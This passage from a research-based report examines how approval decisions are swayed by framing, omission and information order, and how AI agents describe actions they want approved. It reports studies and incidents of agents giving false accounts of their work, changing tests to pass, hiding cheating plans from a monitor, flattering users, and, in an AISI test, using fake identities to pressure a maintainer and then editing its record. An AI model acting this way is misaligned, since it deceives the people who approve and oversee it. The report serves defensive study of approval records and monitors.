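| Deaths (155 people) | 400 people will die: 22% chose this | One-third chance that nobody dies, two-thirds that 600 do: 78% |

The result has held up well, though the effect is probably smaller than it first appeared. When Richard Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples for the first Many Labs project, published in 2014, they found an effect roughly half the original size. Experts show the effect too. In a 1982 study by Barbara McNeil and colleagues, 18% of respondents preferred radiation to surgery for lung cancer when they read survival rates, and 44% did when they read death rates. The effect was no smaller among doctors than among patients.

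The psychologist David Mandel has questioned whether the two versions of the disease problem state the same facts. A reader may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, which makes the certain option seem better than saving exactly 200. Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson tested this by adding the word "exactly" and still found a framing effect. So ambiguity may explain some of the result, but probably not all of it.

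Anyone who writes a request for approval has to frame the decision by putting some fact first, choosing a unit and comparing the outcome with something. It would therefore be unreasonable to call an approval defective just because another wording might have produced a different answer.

An accurate statement can mislead an approver through what its wording implies. Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie pointed out that a speaker's choice of frame often carries information. For example, people are more likely to call a glass half empty if it used to be full, so listeners can sensibly infer that it was. A frame misleads when the listener's inference is false, or when the writer tries several wordings and keeps the one that gets consent.

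At the imaginary dam, a request to open the gate might say that nine homes in ten will stay dry. This is misleading if it makes the engineer think that all ten would otherwise flood, when none would. Adding that no homes will flood if the gate stays shut corrects that belief. If the engineer already knows this and still answers differently when told that one home in ten will flood, the wording is affecting the answer. The request could then give both versions, so that the engineer at least notices that the two answers conflict. A record of the exact words would help a reviewer find such cases, while a paraphrase could remove the wording that affected the answer.

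### A second briefing from the other side

Assigning someone else to argue for refusal can remedy both selection and framing. In the example of the 100 requests, suppose an opponent who wants refusals can also test the 60 that passed, and proves that one of them is sound. The approver consents to that one. But only 29 of the other 59 are sound, slightly less than half, so the approver refuses them all. To get any of them approved, the system has to separate sound from unsound requests more accurately, and the opponent can then do the same again. If both can run any test they like, this ends only when the approver knows which 30 are sound.

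Experiments also suggest that people do not correct for a missing side on their own. In *On the Evaluation of One-Sided Evidence* (1996), Lyle Brenner, Derek Koehler and Amos Tversky gave some participants one side's arguments in legal disputes and gave others both sides'. Those who read one side were more confident and less accurate in predicting what jurors would decide. Asking participants to assess the missing side's strength reduced the bias but did not remove it, which is a reason to bring in an actual opponent. Judges also usually hear only one side when they consider search warrant applications.

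Whether the opponent sincerely disagrees may matter. Charles Schwenk's 1990 review of experiments found that a devil's advocate led to better decisions than a single expert's recommendation did. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that sincere dissenters stimulated more original thinking than people playing the part. Some people in Washington sincerely doubted the reports on 4 August. Hanyok quotes Ray Cline, then a deputy director of the CIA, who recalled that his staff knew the reports were bad but "were told only to give the facts".

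A second briefing can also add errors. In 1976 the CIA let a panel of outside critics, known as Team B, reassess its evidence on Soviet nuclear forces. Team B expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, roughly twice the number it actually had. The approver should treat the opponent as another sender with a stake in the decision. The opponent also needs access to the material that the first briefer left out. An opponent who had seen only NSA's translation could have questioned its wording, but would not have known about the towing.

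### Controlling the order of information

Forensic scientists have developed a different safeguard for the way early information affects how people read later evidence. In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer. The Justice Department's inspector general later concluded that the examiners had partly reasoned backwards: details they saw in Mayfield's prints had influenced what they saw in the blurred print from Spain.

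In a small experiment published in 2006, Itiel Dror, David Charlton and Ailsa Péron gave each of five fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match about five years earlier, but said that the prints were from the Mayfield error. Three examiners now said that the prints did not match, one could not decide, and only one repeated the original answer. Five people are too few to estimate how often this happens, but each examiner was judging the same prints as before.

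Linear sequential unmasking, which Dror and colleagues proposed in 2015, controls and documents the order in which an examiner receives information:

1. The examiner studies the print from the crime scene alone and marks its features.
2. The examiner records those marks, and how confident he or she is in them, before seeing the suspect's print.
3. The examiner then compares the two prints. Changes to the earlier marks are allowed within limits, and the file keeps both versions.
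4. Information that is irrelevant to the comparison, such as a confession, stays out of the examiner's sight.

In a 2015 study, Bradford Ulery and colleagues asked 170 fingerprint examiners to mark a print's features before and after seeing the comparison print. Examiners added or deleted features in about 90% of the comparisons they declared a match. Many changes may have been legitimate, since a clear print can help someone read a blurred one. But in the study's one false match, the examiner had added almost all the matching features after seeing the comparison print, which the final marks alone would not have shown.

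There is much less evidence that the procedure reduces errors in real cases, partly because usually nobody knows the right answer. The procedure also takes longer, and someone has to decide what the examiner may see at each stage. An expert sometimes needs context to do the job properly, so withholding too much can also cause mistakes.

The equivalent for an approval would be to let the approver read the evidence and record a provisional view before seeing the recommendation. A similar step might have helped NSA's analysts in 1964. They were unsure whether the message about the "sacrificed" ships concerned that night's battle, and connected the two because the times overlapped. Hanyok calls this a "coin toss". If an analyst had translated the message before hearing about the battle, a later reader could have seen which parts came from the Vietnamese text and which from news of the battle.

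The approver needs enough time for this, which Captain Rogers did not have aboard Vincennes. The evidence also has to be reasonably complete. If someone has already removed the decisive report, its absence will make both the approver's provisional view and the final one wrong.

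## What changes when an AI system describes the action it wants approved?

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it edit files, run programs or send email on someone's behalf. Before a risky step, the software around it usually asks the user for permission, and the agent often writes part of the request. An agent can choose an action, describe it to the approver and then carry it out, so a single error or manipulation can affect all three steps. In 1964, by contrast, the NSA analysts who produced the mistaken translation did not also plan the air strikes.

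### How an agent asks for permission

Most of the evidence concerns coding agents, which write and test software on the user's own computer. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, compared six of these products, including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. They work in roughly the same way:

1. The model writes a line of text that names a tool and what to do with it, such as a command to run.
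2. A program called the harness checks the line against its rules, then runs the command, refuses it or asks the user.
3. The harness returns the result to the model, which proposes the next step.

A session can repeat this cycle hundreds of times. The harness's rules mostly match patterns in a command's text, and the user who has to approve the command sees much the same text. That text doesn't reliably show what the command will do to the files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the script do anything the user could do.

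Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing files or of flaws that would allow such misuse. Problems with the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt did not make clear what the command would do. Some cases involved both. Users who turn the prompts off often do so to avoid hundreds of them per session.

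Where a report recorded the agent's reaction afterwards, 68% of agents carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, 21% acknowledged the harm and 11% gave a false account, such as invented test results. One agent reported "No problems occurred" just after erasing a file. People rarely post about an agent that described its work correctly, so these figures don't show how often agents are wrong. They do suggest that an agent's description of a mistaken action will often contain the same mistake, as when an agent that has confused two folders says it is deleting the right one.

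The description is even less reliable if someone has planted instructions in a file or web page that the agent reads, because those instructions can influence what the agent tells the user. Security researchers have published attacks in which a compromised agent gets a harmful command approved by describing it as harmless.

A description is useful evidence only if the agent would have described a harmful action differently. Suppose 5% of an agent's requests are harmful, and the agent describes all of the safe requests and 80% of the harmful ones as harmless. A request described as harmless then still has about a 4% chance of being harmful.

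### Showing the action instead of the description

Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, proposes taking the description out of the agent's hands. Weng calls the goal consent integrity and sets four conditions for it:

1. **Truthful rendering.** A trusted program outside the agent, the mediator, works out what to show the approver from the action itself and ignores the agent's account of it.
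2. **Faithfulness.** The display includes the facts that matter for security, such as where data will go, whether the command reads passwords and whether it destroys anything permanently.
3. **Trusted path.** The agent cannot write on the display, cover it up or answer in the approver's place.
4. **Binding.** Only the action on the display can run under that approval.

Trusted displays for payments already have much the same aim. The second condition is harder to meet for agents, because a payment has an amount and a payee, while a command may start a program that does almost anything. No mediator can work out the effects of every command in advance, so Weng settles for a weaker guarantee that the mediator may report that it cannot explain a command but must never present a dangerous one as safe.

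Weng built a prototype of about 500 lines of code that analyses commands, displays the result and binds the approval to the command. Weng assumed there was already a trusted path and a barrier that forces every action through the mediator. Weng tested the prototype on two public catalogues that other people had compiled.

Weng generated 1,330 commands from the first catalogue, which lists ways to abuse ordinary programs. The prototype flagged a specific danger in 405 of them, marked 792 as impossible to inspect, and passed the other 133 (10.0%) without any warning. The second catalogue contains 28,798 examples of normal commands, and the prototype marked 87.0% of them as impossible to inspect.

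Both results depend on the prototype's list of trusted programs. Every abuse the prototype silently passed used a listed program, and nearly all the ordinary commands it could not inspect used an unlisted one. A longer list would mean fewer prompts and more missed abuses. Weng concludes that a mediator that inspects only commands can adjust this trade-off but cannot avoid it.

The 87.0% figure probably overstates the burden on a real user. The second catalogue covers 6,503 tools with fewer than five examples each on average, so obscure tools count for much more than they would in a developer's daily work. The 10.0% figure will also change as the prototype does, and a few added rules have already lowered it from 15.0%. The outside catalogues are better evidence than Weng's own tests, in which an earlier version let nothing through silently even though it was missing common abuses. Weng did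 not test whether people understand the new display.

Another approach is to let the command run and then show the user what it did. Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS that keeps an agent's changes in a holding area, apart from the real files. At the end of the session, the user sees which files the agent added, changed, renamed or deleted, and accepts or discards the changes. The agent can also check the effects of each command as it works. In 11 tests with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes looked to the agent like part of the task, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted the user less.

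This works only for actions that someone can undo. A leaked password can't be made secret again, so YoloFS asks the user before the agent opens sensitive files. YoloFS also has no control over an email once the agent has sent it.

### When everything on the screen is true

An approver may also see exactly what an agent is about to do and still lack the fact that makes it wrong. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Instructions planted in one supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

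The screen shows the correct tool, file and recipient, and the user has allowed the agent to write to the auditor. The request could meet all four of Weng's conditions. The user would refuse it only after connecting the attachment to an earlier step the agent took and to the original instruction. This report classes the failure as selection, but it can happen without anyone choosing what to leave out, because approval prompts normally show only the next step.

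Hossain and colleagues tested four interfaces for presenting such requests, using 80 volunteers, 20 per interface. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, six about harmless requests and six about unsafe ones, for a total of 960. The scenarios involved email and calendars, shared documents, and purchasing.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
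| A plain prompt with a short description | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 16 seconds |
| The same, with the exact details of the action | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instruction and a complete log in time order | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 39 seconds |
| The same facts as in the row above, assembled into a consequence | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 33 seconds |

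In the invoice example, the last interface quotes the user's instruction at the top. Just above the buttons, it states that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the agent would send it to the auditor, with links to the log events that support this. The reviewer still has to judge whether the action breaks the rule, because the interface doesn't state that it does.

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information, and the evidence that assembling it helps is weaker. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the last interface reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log. Their 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so there may have been no benefit. When an unsafe request depended on a chain of several earlier steps, reviewers approved 7 of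 30 with each interface, possibly because a single sentence is too short to explain the chain.

The reviewers were unpaid volunteers from social media, and the researchers did not register their analysis in advance. Half of the requests were also unsafe, a far higher share than in normal work. Suppose instead that one request in 100 is unsafe and that people approve at the rates in the table. Out of 10,000 requests, reviewers using the plain prompt would approve 55 unsafe ones. The last interface would prevent about 31 of those approvals, but reviewers would also refuse about 580 more harmless requests. That might be worthwhile for bank transfers but not for calendar invitations. Real reviewers would probably also become less careful after approving harmless requests all week.

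All the consequence statements in the study were correct, but in practice software has to produce them. The researchers tested their software for this separately. Their monitor uses a record of the agent's actions, not what the agent writes about them, and traces each file back to its sources. It raised an alert at 107 of 120 points where the next action would break the user's rules. When the researchers let it block actions automatically, the number of malicious runs that ended in an unauthorised effect fell from 52 of 120 to 6 with one small model and from 58 to 7 with another. The agents also completed slightly fewer legitimate tasks.

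The monitor needs a complete record. It detected 86% of the violations that depended on earlier steps when it had a record of every event, but only 64% when some events were missing. If it misses a violation, the reviewer gets no warning and may trust the screen more because it looks thorough. Hossain and colleagues say the next study should show reviewers deliberately wrong summaries and measure how many they catch.

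### How model-written summaries change decisions

UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes a similar experiment with shoppers, in which 70 people read either original product reviews or language models' summaries of them. Those who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, against 52% for those who read the originals. That is a difference of 32 percentage points, or a relative increase of about 62%, though the article describes it as "32% more likely".

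The researchers chose reviews whose tone had changed drastically in the summary, for example from negative to positive, so the experiment shows how much a skewed summary can matter but doesn't measure the effect of a typical one. The models changed the tone in 26.5% of all the reviews they summarised. They were mostly small models, plus the much older GPT-3.5, so newer ones may do better.

A change in tone is also not always a mistake. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan et al., 2025), an earlier version of the research, includes a review of a tablet that begins with praise and ends with the customer returning it. Tone-rating software rated the review neutral and its summary negative. A shopper who read only the summary would still have learned the most important fact, that the customer returned the tablet.

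Two larger experiments were randomised and preregistered. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Spiro, 2025), 2,004 people saw mock search results on disputed public issues. Those who saw an AI summary shifted their attitudes and policy support towards its position.

Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, studied how the order in which 278 people read AI summaries and customer reviews affected their opinions. Whichever they read first set their opinion. Customer reviews could later shift it, but AI summaries could not. Participants often underestimated how much the summaries had influenced them.

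None of these people were approving an agent's actions, and choosing a radio is easier to reverse than deleting a database. Still, the results are a reason not to put the agent's summary at the top of an approval prompt. They also suggest that approvers who say they ignored the summary may be wrong.

### How training on approval rewards looking right

Developers train many language models partly on human judgements. People rate or compare answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers they prefer. These raters are also approvers, and training rewards whatever they approve, including answers with errors they fail to notice.

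Suppose raters approve 90% of correct answers, 20% of wrong answers that look careless and 70% of wrong answers that look polished. A model that is right half the time, and whose wrong answers look careless, gets approval for 55% of its answers. If it learns to be right 60% of the time, its approval rate rises to 62%. If it instead learns only to polish its wrong answers, the rate rises to 80%. Training on these approvals can therefore favour polish over accuracy, even if nobody wants the model to deceive.

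In December 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center described an extreme form of this problem, which they called eliciting latent knowledge. They imagined an AI system that controls a vault to protect a diamond while its overseers watch through cameras. If training rewards whatever looks good on camera, the system may learn to put a false picture in front of the lens while a thief takes the diamond. The system controlling the vault would then be falsifying the readings itself, without the outside break-in that Stuxnet's creators needed.

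The system might still accurately predict internally what happens to the diamond. The researchers studied how to train it to answer truthfully when someone asks whether the diamond is still there. People can supply correct answers only for situations they understand, and at least two strategies fit all of those answers. The system could report its own prediction, or it could say what a person watching the cameras would believe. These strategies give different answers only when the cameras mislead people, and in those cases the trainers don't know which answer to reward. The researchers examined many training methods and found a possible way for each to fail.

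This thought experiment concerned a system far more capable than any that existed. An agent's request for approval raises the same problem, because training may lead the agent to write what the approver will accept instead of what will happen.

Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested a more ordinary version in 2024. They used human feedback to train models that answered questions about long passages and wrote computer programs, then gave evaluators three to ten minutes to judge each answer. The training made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. Evaluators accepted wrong answers about 24 percentage points more often for the reading questions and 18 points more often for the programs. Some of the wrong programs passed the simple tests evaluators tried, and the code had become harder to read. The models were small and the evaluators had little time, but people who approve an agent's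 requests are often rushed too.

A related problem led OpenAI to withdraw an update to its model GPT-4o in April 2025, within days of releasing it. The new version flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. OpenAI later said it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thought had helped weaken another signal that kept flattery in check. Later that year, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. Participants in their experiments also rated the flattering answers as better, so training on such ratings would reward more flattery.

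An overseer can check a model's answer by also reading the reasoning that many models write out first. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that cheated on programming tasks and often wrote down its plan to do so. A second model could detect the cheating by reading those plans. But when the researchers used the second model's verdicts to penalize the first in training, the first model learned to hide its plans and still cheated at a significant rate, so its written reasoning was no longer useful evidence.

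Some of the reports that Zhong and colleagues published in 2026 fit the same pattern. Users found that agents had changed a program's tests to make them pass instead of fixing the program. The reports can't show what caused this. Rewarding a model for passing automated tests could produce the same behaviour even if no human approved anything during training.

### An agent that invented supporters

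In late July 2026, an agent running on Anthropic's model Mythos 5 used false identities to try to win a stranger's approval. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the agent with a hacking challenge on a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, the agent went beyond the simulation and proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project, whose code anyone can read and offer to improve.

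The approvers in this case were the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept. The agent researched them, created several fake identities and used them to pressure one maintainer to accept the change. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code.

The fake identities were false input. A maintainer who sees several people support a change may reasonably assume that each judged it independently, but one agent controlled all the identities. The maintainer could still examine the proposed code, unlike an approver who sees only an agent's summary.

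AISI had made unusual behaviour more likely. It had switched off the developers' filters against hacking, given the agents open internet access and not told them to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a faulty instruction also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the task. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. It does not yet know whether the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. The incident shows that an agent can behave this way without anyone telling it to deceive, but not how often agents would do so in ordinary use.

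AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. It partly credits the maintainer and a member of the public who suspected the code and opened it only in an isolated environment. It adds that in several cases the attempt failed because people were alert, and no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent.

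## What would a record of the approver's inputs have to contain?

The agent that AISI tested edited its earlier activity after someone challenged it, so a person who visited the project later might not have seen what the maintainer saw. An input record has to preserve what reached the approver at the time and how it got there. The table lists the layers the record would need for the engineer at the imaginary dam.

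| Layer | What the record stores | At the dam |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The original data, its time, and the device or person that produced it | The gauge's own signed readings |
| Processing | Each program that changed the data, with its version, settings and output, and the prompt if it was a language model | The summary, the model that wrote it and the instructions the model received |
| Display | The exact words and images on the approver's screen | An image of the request as the engineer saw it |
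| Order and timing | When each item appeared, and when the approver signed | The recommendation appeared before the rain forecast |
| Approver's actions | What the approver opened, searched for or asked | The engineer opened the forecast but not the gate inspection |
| Material not shown | A list of what the sources held at the time | A ranger's report of campers downstream |

If a language model summarised information for the approver, the record has to contain the summary itself, because investigators may not be able to reproduce it. Most systems choose each word partly at random, so the same model can write a different summary from the same prompt, and its developer may have replaced the model by the time anyone investigates. The record also needs the prompt, because "summarise these reports" and "summarise the case for opening the gate" would produce different accounts of the same facts.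 The recorded prompt should include every file and web page the model read, since one of them may contain planted instructions.

Standards for recording where data came from already exist. In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium published PROV, a vocabulary for describing things such as reports, the activities that produced them, and the people or programs responsible. C2PA, a standard from a coalition of technology and media companies, attaches a signed history to a photo, video or document so that software can detect later changes to the file. Neither standard shows whether the original data was true. PROV could describe the act of showing a report to the engineer, but something would still have to observe the screen to record what it displayed.

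### Available, displayed and understood

Information is available if the approver could have obtained it, displayed if it appeared on the approver's screen, and understood if the approver knew what it meant. Aboard USS Vincennes, the airliner's true altitude was available throughout. Investigators could not tell whether the captain's console displayed it, and he did not understand that the aircraft was climbing.

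A machine can record what was available to the approver fairly well, using an index of the files and the approver's access rights. It can record what was displayed if it captures the screen itself, since the data sent to a screen may not match what appears there. Speech needs a separate recording, which the Vincennes investigators lacked.

No machine can directly record whether an approver understood the material, although timing can sometimes rule it out. Four reports of 1,500 words each take about 24 minutes to read at 250 words a minute, so an engineer who signs after 90 seconds has not read them all. Waiting half an hour to sign doesn't prove that the engineer read them, because he or she may have been doing something else. Eye-tracking would show where the engineer looked, but not what he or she concluded.

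The approver's own words are better evidence. Pilots repeat an air traffic controller's instructions so that the controller can catch a mistake. Before signing, the engineer could likewise type what the gate will do and whom the water will reach. If the engineer writes "nobody is downstream", a colleague who knows about the campers can object in time. But an approver who has to do this fifty times a day will probably start pasting in the same sentence.

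### Four reports out of forty

Suppose the engineer approves a 10% opening on the basis of four reports: the reservoir level, the rain forecast, the gate inspection and the state of the river below the dam. A program hashes each report and combines the hashes in pairs:

*h*₁ = Hash(report 1), and likewise for *h*₂, *h*₃ and *h*₄

*a* = Hash(*h*₁, *h*₂)

*b* = Hash(*h*₃, *h*₄)

root = Hash(*a*, *b*)

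The engineer then signs Hash(root, action), where the action is the exact order, such as "open gate 2 by 10% at 14:00". The root is the top hash of a Merkle tree, a structure Ralph Merkle devised in the 1970s.

If someone later removes a warning about a worn hinge from report 3, *h*₃, *b* and the root all change, and the engineer's signature no longer matches. A forger would need the engineer's private key to sign the new version. The engineer has that key, so somebody else should keep a copy of the original signature.

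A tree lets the owner disclose one report and keep the others secret, which a single hash of all four reports would not allow. To prove that report 3 was among the four, the owner hands over report 3, *h*₄ and *a*. A reviewer computes *h*₃, then *b*, then the root, and checks the signature. The owner supplies at most six hashes for a tree of 40 reports, and at most 20 for a million.

The tree does not reveal omissions. If the ranger had reported the campers and the program that assembled the request had left that report out, the tree and the signature would still be valid, because the tree covers only what someone put into it.

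To make the omission detectable, the source has to commit to a complete list beforehand. Suppose the river authority numbers each report as it arrives and has 40 by 13:50. It builds a hash tree over all 40, signs the root together with the number 40 and the time, and sends the result to an outside body. The engineer's record must include this signed commitment and prove the four reports' positions in the list, say 6, 17, 31 and 38.

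A reviewer can check those four positions and see that the engineer did not receive the other 36 reports. If the ranger's report is number 23, the reviewer can ask for it. The authority must then produce it or openly fail to, and can't substitute a harmless report because the hash would not match. The Senate's Gulf of Tonkin investigators did not have a list like this.

A dishonest authority could still keep two lists, one with the ranger's report for the outside body and one without it for the engineer's record. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, was built to address a similar problem. Its logs are tamper-evident and append-only, so the operator can prove that a certificate is in the log and that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order. If outsiders compare the signed roots they have received and find two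 different roots for the same number of entries, they know the operator has kept two versions of the log. The river authority could publish its signed roots in the same way without publishing any reports.

Someone also has to decide which sources the list must cover. If the ranger telephoned the warning or filed it with another agency, the authority's list would be complete without containing it. The authority could also hide the warning among 4,000 routine gauge readings, each listed separately. A useful list therefore needs short descriptions of its items, preferably written by someone who does not know which decision they will affect.

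### Screens that sign what they show

A hash tree protects the reports but does not show that they reached the screen. *Protected Confirmation*, a feature of Google's Android phone software, is designed to provide evidence that they did. It displays a message on a part of the screen that is meant to remain trustworthy even if attackers have taken over Android itself. According to Android's documentation for app developers, when the user agrees, the phone signs data that includes the text the user saw. The bank or other recipient checks the signature and uses attestation to confirm that the signing key works only with this kind of confirmation.

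This requires every component involved to have trusted firmware, the built-in software that controls it, according to Android's *Protected confirmation implementation*. The driver for the display panel matters especially because it could stop the user from seeing the message. Buttons need protection too, so that the phone's ordinary software cannot imitate a press.

The feature's future is uncertain. A change to Android's code, *Deprecate uses of Android Protected Confirmation* in OmniROM (an independent version of Android), marks it as something developers should stop using. According to the accompanying note, each manufacturer had to write and maintain its own screen code, which was expensive, and few app developers used the feature. The note acknowledges that the more common alternatives are less secure. Another OmniROM change, *Revert "Deprecate uses of Android Protected Confirmation"*,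 undid a partial deprecation made by mistake.

Web browsers offer a cheaper and weaker version. W3C's *Secure Payment Confirmation* (2026) specifies a payment window that the browser draws itself, so that a malicious web page cannot change or bypass it. The user's device signs the amount, the currency, the payee and the name of the bank card, and the bank verifies the signature. The user still has to trust the browser and the computer.

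The standard deals with small differences between available and displayed information. A browser may leave out some of the logos that a merchant supplies, but the signed data must not list any logo that the user did not see. If the card's picture comes from a web address, the signature covers only the address, so someone could later replace the picture. If the merchant puts the picture's data inside the address, the signature covers the picture too.

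However, the merchant supplies the payment details that the browser displays. It could tell the bank that a purchase costs $100 and have the browser show the customer $1. The signature would be genuine, and the display would match what the merchant sent the browser. To catch the fraud, the bank has to compare the signed amount with the amount the merchant requested. W3C points out that in ordinary online payments the bank has no signed amount to compare and has to trust the merchant's checkout page.

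Secure Payment Confirmation is still a draft. It reached the Candidate Recommendation stage in June 2023, according to W3C (2023), and the July 2026 version is at the same stage. To advance, it needs two independent browsers that support it and work alike. Chrome will get a feature that tells websites which parts of the standard a browser supports, according to the March minutes of W3C's *Web Payments Working Group* (2026).

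Both tools sign a short message about a single transaction. A bank could use either to show what its customer agreed to pay, but neither would record the reports, summaries or phone calls that led the customer to agree.

### Signing an AI agent's exact action

AI agents need a more flexible record because their actions vary much more than payments do. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) examined ten agent runtimes, the software that runs agents and pauses them for approval. It found none that produced a signed approval record that a third party could verify. The runtimes stored approvals as unsigned yes-or-no values or similar markers.

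That finding comes from reading the runtimes' programming interfaces, not from a test, and one of the ten has no built-in approval step. The study also left out Claude Code, Codex CLI and Cursor, and a company could add signed records to any of these runtimes itself. The study did test eight approval mechanisms, and in four of them someone could change the action after the approval.

Their own design, called Agent Step-Up, puts a separate computer, the gateway, between the agent and its tools:

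1. The agent sends the gateway the action it wants to take.
2. The gateway writes the action in a standard form and computes a hash of it.
3. The user opens a page on a phone, where the gateway shows a card with the action's details. The agent's own explanation sits in a closed box labelled untrusted.
4. If the user agrees, the phone signs a code computed from the hash. It uses a passkey, a private key that the user unlocks with, for example, a fingerprint.
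5. The gateway carries out the action it stored. If the agent has sent a different version in the meantime, the gateway refuses it.

The signature proves that the phone signed that hash, but not that the user saw the action, because the phone's signing component has no display and the user relies on the web page. Kodathala and colleagues checked this with Tamarin, a program that searches security protocols for flaws. When they dropped the assumption that the page is honest, they found that it could show one action and have the phone sign another, and the signature would still pass every check.

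The hash also leaves out the agent's explanation. This makes sense for authorisation, since the explanation does not change what the gateway will do. But users can open the box and read the explanation, and it may persuade them to approve. To serve as an input record, the signed data would also have to cover the explanation and whether the user opened it.

The researchers compared the trusted card with a prompt that showed only the agent's description. The table gives the share of attacks that got through.

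| Approver | Agent's description | Trusted card |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation that compares the display with the user's task | 54% | 3% |
| Simulation that believes the agent's text whenever it appears | 54% | 54% |
| 15 language models | 70% | 2% |

In one attack on the language models, the user asked the agent to email a report to a boss, and the agent added a hidden copy to a stranger. All 15 models approved the request when they read the agent's description, which did not mention the copy, but refused it when they saw the card, which listed both recipients.

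There were no human subjects, so these figures don't measure how often people would catch the attacks. The first simulation compares every detail perfectly, which no person does. In the second, removing the agent's explanation from the card reduced successful attacks from 54% to 5%, so much depends on what the approver reads. The volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment missed many unsafe requests even with the best display.

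Fuller displays can also lead approvers to refuse harmless requests. The language models refused 16% of harmless requests when shown the card and none when shown the description. Most of those refusals came from a flaw in the test, in which the card showed placeholder text instead of a real message. Without those refusals, the rate would have been about 2%.

Showing the card on a separate phone did not measurably reduce successful attacks compared with showing a trusted card on the agent's own computer. But none of the experiments tested tampering with that computer's display, which is the main danger a second device would protect against. The phone also produces the signature that outsiders can check. When the simulated agent sent many requests to get one through, it succeeded in 45% to 60% of trials, even with limits on the number of requests.

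### What European law requires

*Article 12* of the European Union's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. High-risk systems include those for certain uses, such as hiring, and some that are part of regulated products, such as medical devices. *Record-keeping*, a guide to the Act, notes that the Act does not specify which data to record. That depends on the system's purpose and a risk assessment.

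The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Logs from these systems must at least include the time of each use, the database searched, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. But the Act defines input data as data that an AI system receives. A log would therefore need to include the camera image and the name of the officer who confirmed the match, but not what the officer saw on screen, which might have shown a low match score or left out the second-best candidate.

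According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the AI Act requires a system to be supplied to the organisation using it in a form that lets the people overseeing it understand its limits and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. These are design requirements, and they do not oblige anyone to record what an overseer saw. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a journal article, argues that the Act focuses on the companies that provide the systems and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias.

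Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to keep the logs for at least six months, according to *Record-Keeping*, a compliance guide from the company BAUER GROUP. Six months may be enough to investigate a wrongly rejected job application if the investigation starts soon afterwards, but it would be too short for an inquiry like the senators' into the Gulf of Tonkin, which began more than three years after the event.

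None of these three duties applies yet. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, but that year the European Union postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. These requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products. The postponement includes Article 26, since the European Commission's *Article 12* page places the duties of organisations using the systems in a postponed section. Systems on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

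It is debatable how far Article 12 covers the human side of a decision. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that logging a system's inputs, outputs and errors is not enough to comply when people and AI systems work together. It proposes also recording who had authority at each stage, when people checked the system's work, and who made the final decision. A narrower interpretation seems at least as natural, because Article 12 refers to tracing how the system functions. Under that interpretation, the log would include what a person saw only if the system had output it. A coding agent that asks to delete files may not count as high-risk, in which case Article 12 would not apply to it.

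### Cost, secrecy and surveillance

Storage is cheap. If an approver makes 50 decisions a day and spends two minutes on each, saving a 300-kilobyte screenshot every second takes 1.8 gigabytes a day, or about 400 gigabytes in a working year, which fits on an ordinary disk. The cryptography adds little delay, since the gateway that Kodathala and colleagues built took about 3.5 milliseconds to process a request and about as long to check a signature. Trusted screens cost much more, as Android's manufacturers found. Somebody also has to persuade every source to number its reports, and pay people to examine the records.

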